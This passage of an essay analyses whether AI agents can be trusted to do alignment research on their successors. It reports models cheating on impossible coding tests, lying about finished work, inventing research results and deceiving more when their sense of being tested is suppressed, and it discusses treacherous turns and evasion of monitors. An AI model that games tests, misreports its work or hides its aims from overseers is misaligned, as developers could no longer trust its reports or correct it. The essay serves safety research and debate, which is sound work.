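Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that this is a practical concern. When the company suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, deceptive behaviour increased more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model. Some of the increase may have been a side effect of altering the model's internal activity. But a developer who sees only the ordinary test results can't tell how much of the model's good behaviour depends on its internal representation of being in a test.

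## Can the help mislead when the AI is not trying to deceive?

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that developers could deploy a misaligned successor even if no model in the chain is scheming and each does its safety research in good faith. They worry about a case in which the agents deliver a large body of convincing research and the overall safety assessment shows a low risk, but the assessment is wrong. They set aside two more familiar failures. One is sabotage. In the other, people and agents look for a way to align the next model and don't find one, so the developers at least know that they have failed.

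Their argument runs as follows:

1. The developers need an overall safety assessment that shows low risk and is calibrated.
2. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Research on these tasks will therefore contain errors that reviewers don't notice, whether people do it or agents trained on people's judgements.
4. Other sciences correct such errors by trial and error, but nobody can safely do this with a dangerous model.
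5. Errors in AI research are likely to be harder to catch than errors in human research.

If all of this is true, the developers could be confident and badly mistaken even though nobody has deceived them.

### Tasks that nobody can mark reliably

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether somebody has done it correctly. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but it may still be easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, yet people can easily tell whether it does. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which people consistently err in the same direction, so asking more people may just repeat the mistake.

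A safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is judging how much honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models reveal about the model the developers want to deploy. Another is combining all the evidence, which is difficult when many of the studies share assumptions. Choosing which research to pursue is probably a third, and Kirgis's agents were poor at it.

Fuzzy judgements also occur inside work that looks crisp. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Pfau, a co-author of the paper, argues in a separate comment that such judgements run through the whole research process, so people can't isolate and check them. This matters less if most of the small judgements make little difference to the conclusion, as some supporters of automation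 expect, but somebody would have to know which ones are important.

Scientists have often misjudged evidence even when no AI was involved. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists recover from such mistakes because their hypotheses are fairly easy to test. Psychologists have been less good at correcting their mistakes, since psychological hypotheses are harder to test.

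Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. The most direct test is to try something at full scale and measure what happens. In alignment, the decisive test would be to give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it did. Capabilities research seldom faces this trade-off. If a new training method makes a model worse at programming, the developers see this on the next benchmark and try another method. Griffin therefore asks whether AI can automate alignment research at all, and whether it can do so as fast as it automates capabilities research.

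### Why might an AI's mistakes be harder to catch?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons, the first of which is that training optimises AI research for human approval more strongly than anything optimises human research for it. Suppose that 100 papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, which is half of the total. If training on the reviewers' verdicts then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and one-tenth of the subtle ones, the next 100 papers contain one obvious error and nine subtle ones. Reviewers catch only about 18 per cent of these ten errors.

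In this example, whose figures are only illustrative, reviewers found ten errors and missed ten before training. Afterward they find about two and miss about eight. Training has improved the research, but if reviewers assume that they still catch half the errors, they will think that only about two are left. Training for approval can therefore make people overconfident in the research while improving it. The effect would be worse if the agents learned to make subtle errors instead of obvious ones.

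Agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test's wording might reveal that it is a test, even if it looks innocent to a human reviewer.

Another reason is that research by copies of one model is more closely correlated than research by different people. If the system that scored the model in training favoured confident prose, all the copies will probably overstate their results. Agents may eventually also design the measures that other agents optimise, as people designed the score for Wen's agents. A flaw in such a measure would affect every study that relied on it.

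Reviewers who must get through a lot of research quickly will miss more of its errors and find it harder to see how the studies depend on one another. Any two papers might share a hidden assumption, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten papers to 499,500 with 1,000.

A method for aligning superintelligent AI might rest on an argument that people can't follow. For example, an agent that had seen the results of a million experiments might predict that a training method is safe because it recognises a pattern people have no concept for. The agent might be right, but if it were wrong, reviewers couldn't find the error.

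Bowkis and colleagues cite results from impossible programming tasks as evidence that current models already produce unreliable work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29 per cent of samples.

A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces Anthropic's results for several models. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also cheated 45 per cent of the time, so the default rate had not changed over three versions. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. All these rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 trials for each model, so small differences mean little. The GPT-5.5 result came from Apollo Research, an outside tester, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The rate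 for the previous model, GPT-5.4, was 7 per cent.

These figures show that models sometimes misreport work they can't do. The testers could count the false reports only because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show that such reports escape notice. Claiming to have finished an impossible task is also a kind of deception, even if the model has no hidden long-term objective, so the figures are only indirect evidence about honest mistakes.

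### Ten clean tests with one blind spot

Correlation is the easiest part of the argument to work out in numbers. Suppose two tests each miss a hidden flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that in a tenth of cases the flaw lies in a blind spot that the two tests share, so both are certain to miss it. Each test still misses 20 per cent of flaws overall. Its miss rate outside the blind spot, m, must therefore satisfy

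0.1 + 0.9 × m = 0.2,

which makes m one in nine. If the misses outside the blind spot are independent, the chance that both tests miss the flaw is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11.

That is almost three times the 4 per cent chance that two independent tests would both miss a flaw. A developer who tried each test separately on models with planted flaws would not discover the difference, because each test would show a 20 per cent miss rate whether or not the tests were independent.

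The gap widens as the developer adds tests. The table covers the case where the developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has a flaw, no test ever flags a sound model, and every test comes back clean.

| Clean tests | Chance of a flaw, if the tests are independent | Chance of a flaw, if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
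| 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | about 1 in 39 million | 2.4% |

Ten clean results would practically settle the question if the tests were independent, but with the shared blind spot, the last eight add almost no evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which agent N writes ten papers that each provide evidence that agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, a theory that training mainly selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

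When a single model writes all the tests, they are likely to share blind spots because they all rely on the same idea of what misalignment looks like. The danger is greater when the model writes tests for itself. Suppose its developers trained it with a scoring system that rewarded confidence as if it were accuracy, so it now sounds more confident than it should. When they ask it for a test of honesty, it may write marking instructions that favour confident answers, and then pass its own test. The model hasn't tried to deceive anybody, but the same fault in training caused both its overconfidence and the test's failure to detect it.

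Developers could measure how often each pair of tests fails together. This would help, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that studies can depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated. Suppose that three tests each miss half of all flaws, and that a quarter of flaws get past both tests in any pair, as they would if the tests were independent. If the third test always misses the flaws that the first two both miss, a quarter of flaws get past all three, compared with an eighth for three independent tests.

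Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary compared this to the pricing of structured credit before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable for that period, but the combined position was disastrous when prices fell. The reader doubted that better ways to combine the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question how the analysts had framed the problem.

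Safety engineers sometimes use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links the probability of each claim to the probabilities of the claims it depends on. This works for dependencies that people know about, such as two papers that use the same interpretability tool. An agent could choose a few key papers to keep the calculation simple, but the developers would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

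Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The studies would score well if a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to model. But if the original conclusions shared an error, the best-scoring studies would reproduce it.

### Is AI research worse than human research?

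Human researchers also share assumptions, seek approval and overlook one another's errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation makes these problems worse, but they rely more on reasoning than on measurements. They don't compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research, and they conclude only that AI research "could" contain more errors after review than equivalent human research.

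Pfau argues that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have great judgement. One model, or a few closely related ones, can't provide that variety. Wen's agents and Carro's panels of identical models both lacked it, which gives the claim about correlation some experimental support. Giving each of Wen's agents a different starting direction helped, so developers can easily reduce some of the correlation. Using models from several companies might reduce it further, although those models have learned from much of the same text.

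The claim about unfamiliar mistakes is weaker because, if agents and people make different mistakes, each can catch some that the other would miss. A mixed team may therefore have fewer shared blind spots than a team of only agents or only people. Unfamiliar mistakes are more worrying when people do all the reviewing and don't know what to look for.

Evidence published since the paper is mixed. Kirgis's agents drew unsupported conclusions without trying to deceive, which fits the argument, but the human reviewers knew the questions well and noticed. A developer who receives thousands of AI-written papers will rarely have such reviewers. Chen and colleagues warn that even where researchers can measure a failure, they must revise the benchmarks for each model, because tasks become too easy as models improve.

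OpenAI's next generation of models was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming work, according to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. At a rate of one in 400, a research programme of 100,000 tasks would include about 250 objectionable actions, though only some would be invented results. This rate covers only the cases that OpenAI recognised.

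Another reader of the post by Bowkis and colleagues thought they worried too much about miscalibration and too little about bad evidence. People usually give less weight to delegated work when they trust the person doing it less. If developers know that AI research contains errors but don't know where, they might treat millions of AI papers as if they were thousands of human ones. They would then stay close to their earlier opinions, and the main harm would be lost productivity.

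This is a good reply if people discount the evidence by the right amount. They would then see that the evidence didn't establish a low risk, and the plan would fail openly, which is much safer than failing unnoticed. But a company that wants to release its next model has a reason to discount too little. The right discount can also be very large, since ten clean tests that share a blind spot provide barely more evidence than two.

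A third reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought that fewer tasks are truly unsupervisable than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field measure whether their tests have covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. This replaces part of one large judgement with many smaller measurements, and the engineers can add situations they had overlooked. The reader accepted that nobody can prove such coverage is complete, and that it does not help with correlated evidence. On this view, the hardest remaining cases are systems that behave differently because somebody is measuring them.

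In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith is also more hopeful about part of the work. He thinks that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, and that automating it would help a great deal with the rest. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. This doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, because somebody still has to judge what even a sound experiment implies about a more capable model.

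### Can agents learn better judgement?

Developers can't solve the problem by rewarding agents for judgements that people approve of, because people's judgement is itself flawed. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is to train agents on easier tasks, where people can give reliable feedback, and rely on the skill generalising to harder ones.

Weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of learning from a weaker teacher, is motivated by a related hope. Burns and colleagues introduced the problem in 2023, and Wen's agents later worked on it. Researchers can score progress on it because they have the correct answers, which nobody has for the judgements in a safety assessment. A strong model may learn to disregard random mistakes in the teacher's labels, but consistent mistakes look like part of the task.

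Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check those predictions. To predict well, the agent might have to learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent learns to predict the results of unreliable tests. The developers can't discover this by having it design the experiment, because they can't judge the design.

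Some people expect that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve judgement in general, and models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily judge writing, so the models probably learned it from reliable feedback on similar work. Success at writing is therefore little reason to expect good judgement where the feedback is consistently wrong. A developer would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way to evaluate the hard task itself.

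Scalable oversight, the other alternative, aims to improve evaluation by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a test model with a planted flaw is to agent N+1, and experts could disagree. Dividing the task is still worthwhile if the smaller questions are easier to judge correctly than the original, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

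Recombining the answers is a separate problem. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, but a safety assessment breaks into probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine those probabilities.

Pfau has since reported an informal experiment that is slightly encouraging. An AI judge scored solutions after reading another model's criticisms of them. Averaging its scores over many ordinary criticisms helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging criticism usually added little. The combined method did about 20 percentage points better than simple voting. Averaging removes only errors that vary from one criticism to the next, not errors that all the criticisms share, so many of the errors in this experiment must have varied.

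To test these remedies, researchers need hard questions of judgement whose answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can mark but non-experts can't, and finished research that the agents could not have seen in training. They would also ask agents to forecast sets of related events, to test directly whether the agents can handle correlated evidence. In another proposed exercise, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

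The critics have not given up on automation. Irving and Pfau are among the founders of a research organisation first called Sequent and now called Resolution. In its launch post, *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues write that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to provide confidence in alignment before somebody trains a superintelligence. They plan to seek that confidence through scale and automation.

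## Is it too dangerous to ask, and would the help come in time?

Irving and Pfau criticise automated alignment research because they want to do it better. Other critics would prefer developers not to ask a suspect AI for help at all. They argue that its answers could harm the people who read them, that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to use, and that the work would speed up development of even more dangerous systems.

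### Can reading the answer do harm?

In the 2010 discussion below *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a commenter considered asking the AI for a textbook, with exercises, that would teach a team of researchers the theory of friendliness well enough for them to build a friendly AI themselves. Nobody would then need an automatic test for friendliness, which the commenter thought infeasible. But the commenter also recognized that a superintelligence with a motive to deceive could probably fool the textbook's readers. One possible safeguard was to have each group of researchers write a new textbook for the next group, in the hope that any delicate manipulation would be lost in the rewriting.

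Christiano said he would be very afraid of giving an AI such a powerful channel. A book that could take over its readers' minds could also make them write an equally destructive book for the next group.

Another participant doubted that words and diagrams on a page, read at the usual speed, could quickly and reliably take control of anybody. Someone replied that appealing but irrational ideas in ordinary books already win people over, and asked whether the doubter would notice a flaw in the theory if the AI had hidden it with the best hand-waving ever written. The doubter had no confidence of noticing, and wouldn't have trusted such a textbook even from well-meaning human experts, because choosing the axioms is the hard part.

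The discussion conflated two dangers with very different evidence behind them. The first is that a text can mislead readers with errors they don't notice. AI systems can already do this. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, an AI adviser arguing for a wrong answer talked many people out of a right one. The second danger, that a text could take control of its readers, is speculation about far more capable systems, but Yudkowsky takes it seriously. He expects that a superintelligence could influence people in ways he wouldn't understand even after somebody explained what had happened. So he thinks people would need some reason to believe the AI was aligned before they dared to read its arguments, and he asks where they would get that reason. This is the circularity objection again, applied to reading an answer instead of believing it.

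Christiano's filter would avoid both dangers by passing on only answers that a program can check, but another commenter thought that few parts of the friendliness problem would have such answers. A developer who wants an argument for why a training method is safe has to read it. The developer could instead ask a weaker AI, whose answers would be much less risky to read but might not be useful.

### Strong enough to help, weak enough to trust

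Yudkowsky thinks no level of ability makes an AI both safe and useful enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that a company could build an AI too weak to hurt anyone, but says this wouldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The help is therefore valuable only if it prevents those others from building a dangerous AI. People can't do this now, so they would be relying on an AI that can work out things they can't, and he thinks they couldn't check its output.

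The disagreement is about which of two thresholds comes first:

- U, the level of ability at which an AI can do the alignment research that people need
- D, the level at which a value deviation in that AI could be catastrophic

Bootstrapping needs U to be below D, with enough time in between to do the work. Yudkowsky thinks that D comes first.

Christiano doubts that U is a single threshold. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, at first in small ways and well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He thinks no single contribution has to save the world. Aligned systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI might do, and taking up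 opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to grow. He concedes that this doesn't eliminate the problem, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be little time between weak systems and very strong ones.

Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides how capable it is until it can strike. Christiano thinks such an AI is unlikely to take people by surprise, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. He expects people to see one AI do something slightly less spectacular before another does something spectacular.

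In a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, said the helper wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people. He estimated that a few hundred people were then working to avert an AI catastrophe, while tens of thousands were making AI more capable. As a result, a lot of research that people could easily understand was not getting done. For example, researchers could build a lie detector for AI systems, then try to train a model to claim that the sky is green without setting off the detector. If the model eventually succeeds, people learn that the detector would not protect them from a takeover.

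Patel asked whether any number of people less gifted than Einstein could have discovered general relativity. Shulman replied that scientific output declines with ability but doesn't suddenly fall to nothing. He expects a less steep decline in machine learning than in theoretical physics, because so much of the progress comes from experiments and engineering. So if there were time, he would have many copies of a smaller model work separately on small pieces of the problem. That would make it harder for each copy to do something dangerous on the side. The work would go more slowly, but he considers this approach a good use of whatever time people manage to gain.

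The 2026 experiments support Christiano and Shulman on part of the work. Wen's and Chen's agents did well at research that a computer could score, even though they were far from superintelligent. Kirgis's agents did badly without a score. U is therefore low for some alignment research, but nobody knows how high it is for the research that Yudkowsky considers decisive.

The time between U and D may matter as much as their order. Suppose AI agents make alignment research ten times faster. If D comes six months after U, developers get the equivalent of five years of research at the old pace, but a gap of six weeks gives them only a little over one year. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, plans of this kind depend on being able to stop at a system that can do research independently but isn't yet much more competent than people. Stopping there may be hard,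 because the same system could do the research that leads to the next one.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar complaint. Developers might be able to use weaker systems to align stronger ones if progress is slow and coordinated enough, but the essay calls this "Plan B or Plan E" and argues for a better Plan A.

### The treacherous turn

If a weak AI has helped with safety research for a year and done nothing wrong, it could still be a mistake for its makers to trust it, or a stronger version of it, with more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with hidden aims has good reason to cooperate while people can still shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough that they can't, it no longer needs to cooperate and acts on its real aims. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. As the AI gets cleverer, it also gets better at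 seeing what its makers want, so its behaviour may improve even as it becomes more dangerous.

Earlier in their conversation, Patel and Shulman considered how training could produce such an AI. An AI that wants to take control has reason to behave well, because training will alter its aims if it shows them. This holds even if it doesn't care about its own survival, as long as later versions keep the same aim. Training would soon remove compulsive lying, because people would catch the lies, but it might leave an AI that lies only after checking very thoroughly that it can get away with it. As long as people are in charge, that AI is very difficult to tell from an honest one, so by Bayes' rule a long record of good behaviour is only weak evidence of which one the developers have.

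Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's Lear gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him, and he found out too late what they were like.

An AI could also change for the worse without planning to. MIRI's essay argues that great intelligence gives a system new options and new ways of thinking, so some faults may not exist until it is already dangerous. Yudkowsky's rough guess is that about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after an AI learns to deceive its makers, assuming that deception is a typical problem in how early it appears. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in weaker systems, but they would have to predict them.

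Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can see the later problems and work on them. Otherwise, deception alone would be enough to make them fail, so the later problems would hardly matter. Yudkowsky's guess that half of the problems appear later is therefore less discouraging than it sounds.

Carlsmith uses "generalization without room for mistakes" for the general difficulty of inferring from safe tests how an AI will behave in dangerous situations. He doesn't think this alone makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had the opportunity. Engineers also got the moon landing right the first time. And the AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

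Carlsmith also thinks researchers can study an AI's behaviour much more thoroughly than anyone could study a friend's. They can put it in a vast number of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and see how each kind of training affects the results. Other AI systems could do much of this work. But the range of safe tests shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. For example, an AI that is good enough at manipulating people may be dangerous in any ordinary conversation.

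Shulman would look for conditional honesty by staging situations in which an AI wrongly believes it can misbehave undetected. A limited system will sometimes misjudge these situations, though a perfect deceiver would recognise them all. Developers could also ask the AI when a copy of it would lie or put a backdoor into a program, run the experiment it suggests, and reward it if the copy misbehaves. Shulman points out that no human conspiracy has had to survive this kind of pressure, because no government could adjust the conspirators' brains each time they gave something away. His argument depends on the reward working as intended, and an AI might hold back what it knows even when a full answer would earn more reward. Shulman thinks this is relatively unlikely, but he wants researchers to test for it.

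There is little direct evidence on either side. Anthropic's experiment on how Claude Opus 4.7 represents being in a test is relevant, but it falls far short of showing that the model was waiting for an opportunity. Nobody has observed a treacherous turn, but we wouldn't expect to have seen one yet even if Bostrom is right.

### Could the work make matters worse?

Cold Takes expresses hope that AI systems with deliberately limited abilities or aims could do huge amounts of alignment research. For example, developers might train a system to write the code that a particular person would write, rather than whatever code achieves a goal. But such systems might be equally good at making AI more capable, so the plan works only if the leading developers put safety research first.

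Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, expects AI companies to assign their AI researchers as they now assign their human ones, mostly to making AI more capable. He predicts that the leading company will keep saying, as companies do now, that its nearest rival is only months behind, until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. He doubts that companies would change their priorities once their systems came close to being dangerous, because he thinks they are not careful enough today. He guesses that if developers carry out bootstrapping as their plans typically describe it, there is more than a 50 per cent chance that humanity will die. This figure also reflects his doubt that people can judge the work of an AI smarter than they are.

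A reader replied that the share of effort spent on alignment might not have to change. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on alignment, and AI multiplies the work of both groups by 100. The alignment group can now do the work of 5,000 people, and the other group the work of 95,000. Whether 5,000 is enough depends on how much harder alignment becomes as systems get stronger. A shortage of computing power might also hold back capabilities research more than alignment research. The reader still thought that the larger the share spent on alignment, the higher the chance of success would be.

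Some people think that having an AI automate interpretability is itself dangerous. Developers now make models more capable largely by training new ones, which is slow. An AI that fully understood its own network could change it directly, and each improvement would help it find the next. Its abilities might then increase very quickly while its values stayed the same. People who make this argument also doubt that understanding one network would provide a general theory of how to align others.

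One objection is that this understanding would at least let people see a harmful goal forming, since even GPT-4 could tell from a description of a goal whether people would want it. The reply is that the network may contain no such description. A language model predicts the next word, but probably nothing inside it represents doing so as a goal. Its goal may be only an observer's convenient summary of many learned habits.

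The tools are currently too weak to justify either the hope or the fear. The best ones find some planted flaws but miss others, and nobody could use them to redesign a model. The danger would come with the complete understanding that Olah hoped for, so developers would have to be most careful when the tools became good enough to reveal a model's values.

A third risk is false confidence, which the AI's help can cause even without deception. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that bootstrapping will probably leave developers in a fairly ambiguous position, where they might have to gamble on releasing a superhuman system. Yudkowsky adds that even a correct warning might not be enough. Developers who discover that a moderately strong AI plans to kill people still have to work out how to build a stronger one that doesn't, and another company may go ahead anyway.

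### Ten links in a chain

Much of the dispute comes down to how the risk changes from one generation to the next. The earlier figure of about 60 per cent for ten steps assumed a constant 95 per cent chance of success at each. Supporters of bootstrapping expect the later steps to be safer, because each AI that passes brings better tools for checking the next. Suppose that these tools halve the failure rate at every step, from 5 per cent to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The chance that all ten succeed is then

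0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90.

The result is very sensitive to where the failure rate starts and which way it moves:

| Failure rate at the first step | Change from each step to the next | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 60% |
| 5% | Halves | 90% |
| 20% | Halves | 65% |
| 5% | Rises by a fifth | 24% |

When the failure rate halves, most of the danger is in the first few steps. Developers have the least help during those steps, and later improvements can't make up for a failure there. The last row is closer to what the critics expect, because each AI is harder to check than the one before and its tools don't improve enough to compensate.

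The later steps could also become safer without any better tools. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is sound, and that every step succeeds if it is sound but each step fails half the time otherwise. The first step still has a 95 per cent chance of success, but all ten now succeed about 90 per cent of the time, because each success makes it more likely that the method is sound. Carlsmith makes a similar point. He regards each leap to new dangerous situations as a separate try with no second chance, but thinks that a first success is meaningful evidence about the whole approach, and that the AI it produces can help a lot with the next leap.

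The main objection to this reasoning is the treacherous turn. If an AI only appeared to pass, its success is not evidence that the method works, and the next step begins with help from a scheming AI.

The same figures help compare people's overall estimates. In 2023 Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 20 or 25 per cent, depending on the day. Ten equal steps would give that result if each had a failure rate of between 2 and 3 per cent. Dickens's estimate of 50 per cent would require a failure rate of just under 7 per cent. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* criticises Yudkowsky for claiming that takeover is more than 98 per cent likely, which would require a failure rate of about 32 per cent. None of them worked out his estimate this way, and Shulman's covers every way people might avoid a takeover. But the comparison shows that a small disagreement about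 each step can lead to very different overall estimates, and no existing experiment could distinguish a 3 per cent failure rate from a 7 per cent one.

Researchers also haven't measured whether the failure rate falls from one generation to the next. The closest evidence comes from three versions of Claude Opus, whose default rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks did not change. This is weak evidence about a chain of models that ends in superintelligence, because it covers only one kind of cheating in closely related models. The same measurements for more serious faults would settle the question.

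Lawfare's review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Bootstrapping would have to work before then.

### What could people do instead?

If people did all the alignment research themselves, they wouldn't have to trust a suspect AI. Yudkowsky believes they could eventually succeed. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turned out to work. Unlike with the textbook in the 2010 discussion, its authors would be trustworthy. People might write such a textbook themselves if they had a century and unlimited chances to try again,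 but he doesn't expect them to get that much time or that many chances. He also doesn't think theory and experiments on weak systems will be enough. He would rather humanity stopped developing AI and found ways to make people more intelligent before going on.

Slowing down would allow more time for the research, whoever does it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. That is true, but even a modest delay could be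 very valuable to someone who plans to use AI for the research. Shulman would use the extra time to work with smaller and safer models. The reader who answered Dickens thought that even a few years' pause, once AI was roughly as capable as people, would improve the situation massively if developers spent it on safety, but considered such a pause unlikely.

The most cautious choice is not to build such systems at all, so that nobody has to verify their values. But every capable developer would have to comply, and if only the careful ones did, the others would take the lead. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that this is a difficult policy problem. It requires international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Still, he thinks the chance that governments will restrict powerful AI through ordinary politics is higher than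 Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival.

People can both slow development and ask AI for help, and every month of delay reduces the need to rely on a system they can't check. Human research without AI is the slowest option, so it needs the longest delay. Bootstrapping could work with a shorter delay, which is probably its greatest practical advantage, but companies might also take that as a reason not to slow down.

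### What supporters say it needs

Shulman calls the final period, in which automated researchers do most of this work while people check the results, "genuinely terrifying". Still, about half of his hope comes from this period, and the other half from preparing well beforehand. He thinks it could work if people keep physical control of the computers and ask for results they can evaluate even when they can't follow how the AI achieved them. For instance, they could train an AI to get round the safeguards on an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, they know that the safeguards failed, even if they don't understand how. He also imagines governments requiring companies to spend 50 or 90 per cent of their AI budgets on safety, which received less than 1 per cent of the effort in 2023.

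Cold Takes puts more emphasis on restraint. Developers would have to keep using limited systems until they could make stronger ones safe, even though the stronger ones would eventually be more useful and a competitor might already have them. The essay says nearly all of the hopes it describes would probably look much better if AI projects moved cautiously instead of racing. It is skeptical of estimates that put the chance of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90.

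Carlsmith's conditions are more technical. The AI must follow instructions in situations that are safe to test, and it must not fake good behaviour in a way that corrupts the evidence. If developers can secure both, they can study how its behaviour carries over to dangerous situations without the AI working against them. They must also write instructions that rule out seizing power, which he expects to be the easiest part. He is much less sure of the rest. It is still an open question whether people can supervise hard tasks well enough to meet the first condition, and he thinks the available ways of preventing an AI from faking could easily fail. He hopes AI labour will speed up the science needed for all of this, so developers would need some of its help before they had met the conditions for trusting it.
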